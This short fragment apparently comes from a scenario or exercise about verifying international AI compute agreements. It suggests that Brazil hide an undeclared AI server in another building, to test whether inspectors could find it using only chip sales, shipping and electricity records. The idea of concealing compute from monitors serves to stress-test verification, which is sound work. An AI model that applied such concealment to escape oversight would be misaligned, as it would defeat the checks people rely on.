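Brazil should also buy an extra AI server and hide it in another building. The instruments at the declared sites couldn't detect it, so a separate team would have to look for it using only chip sales, shipping and electricity records.
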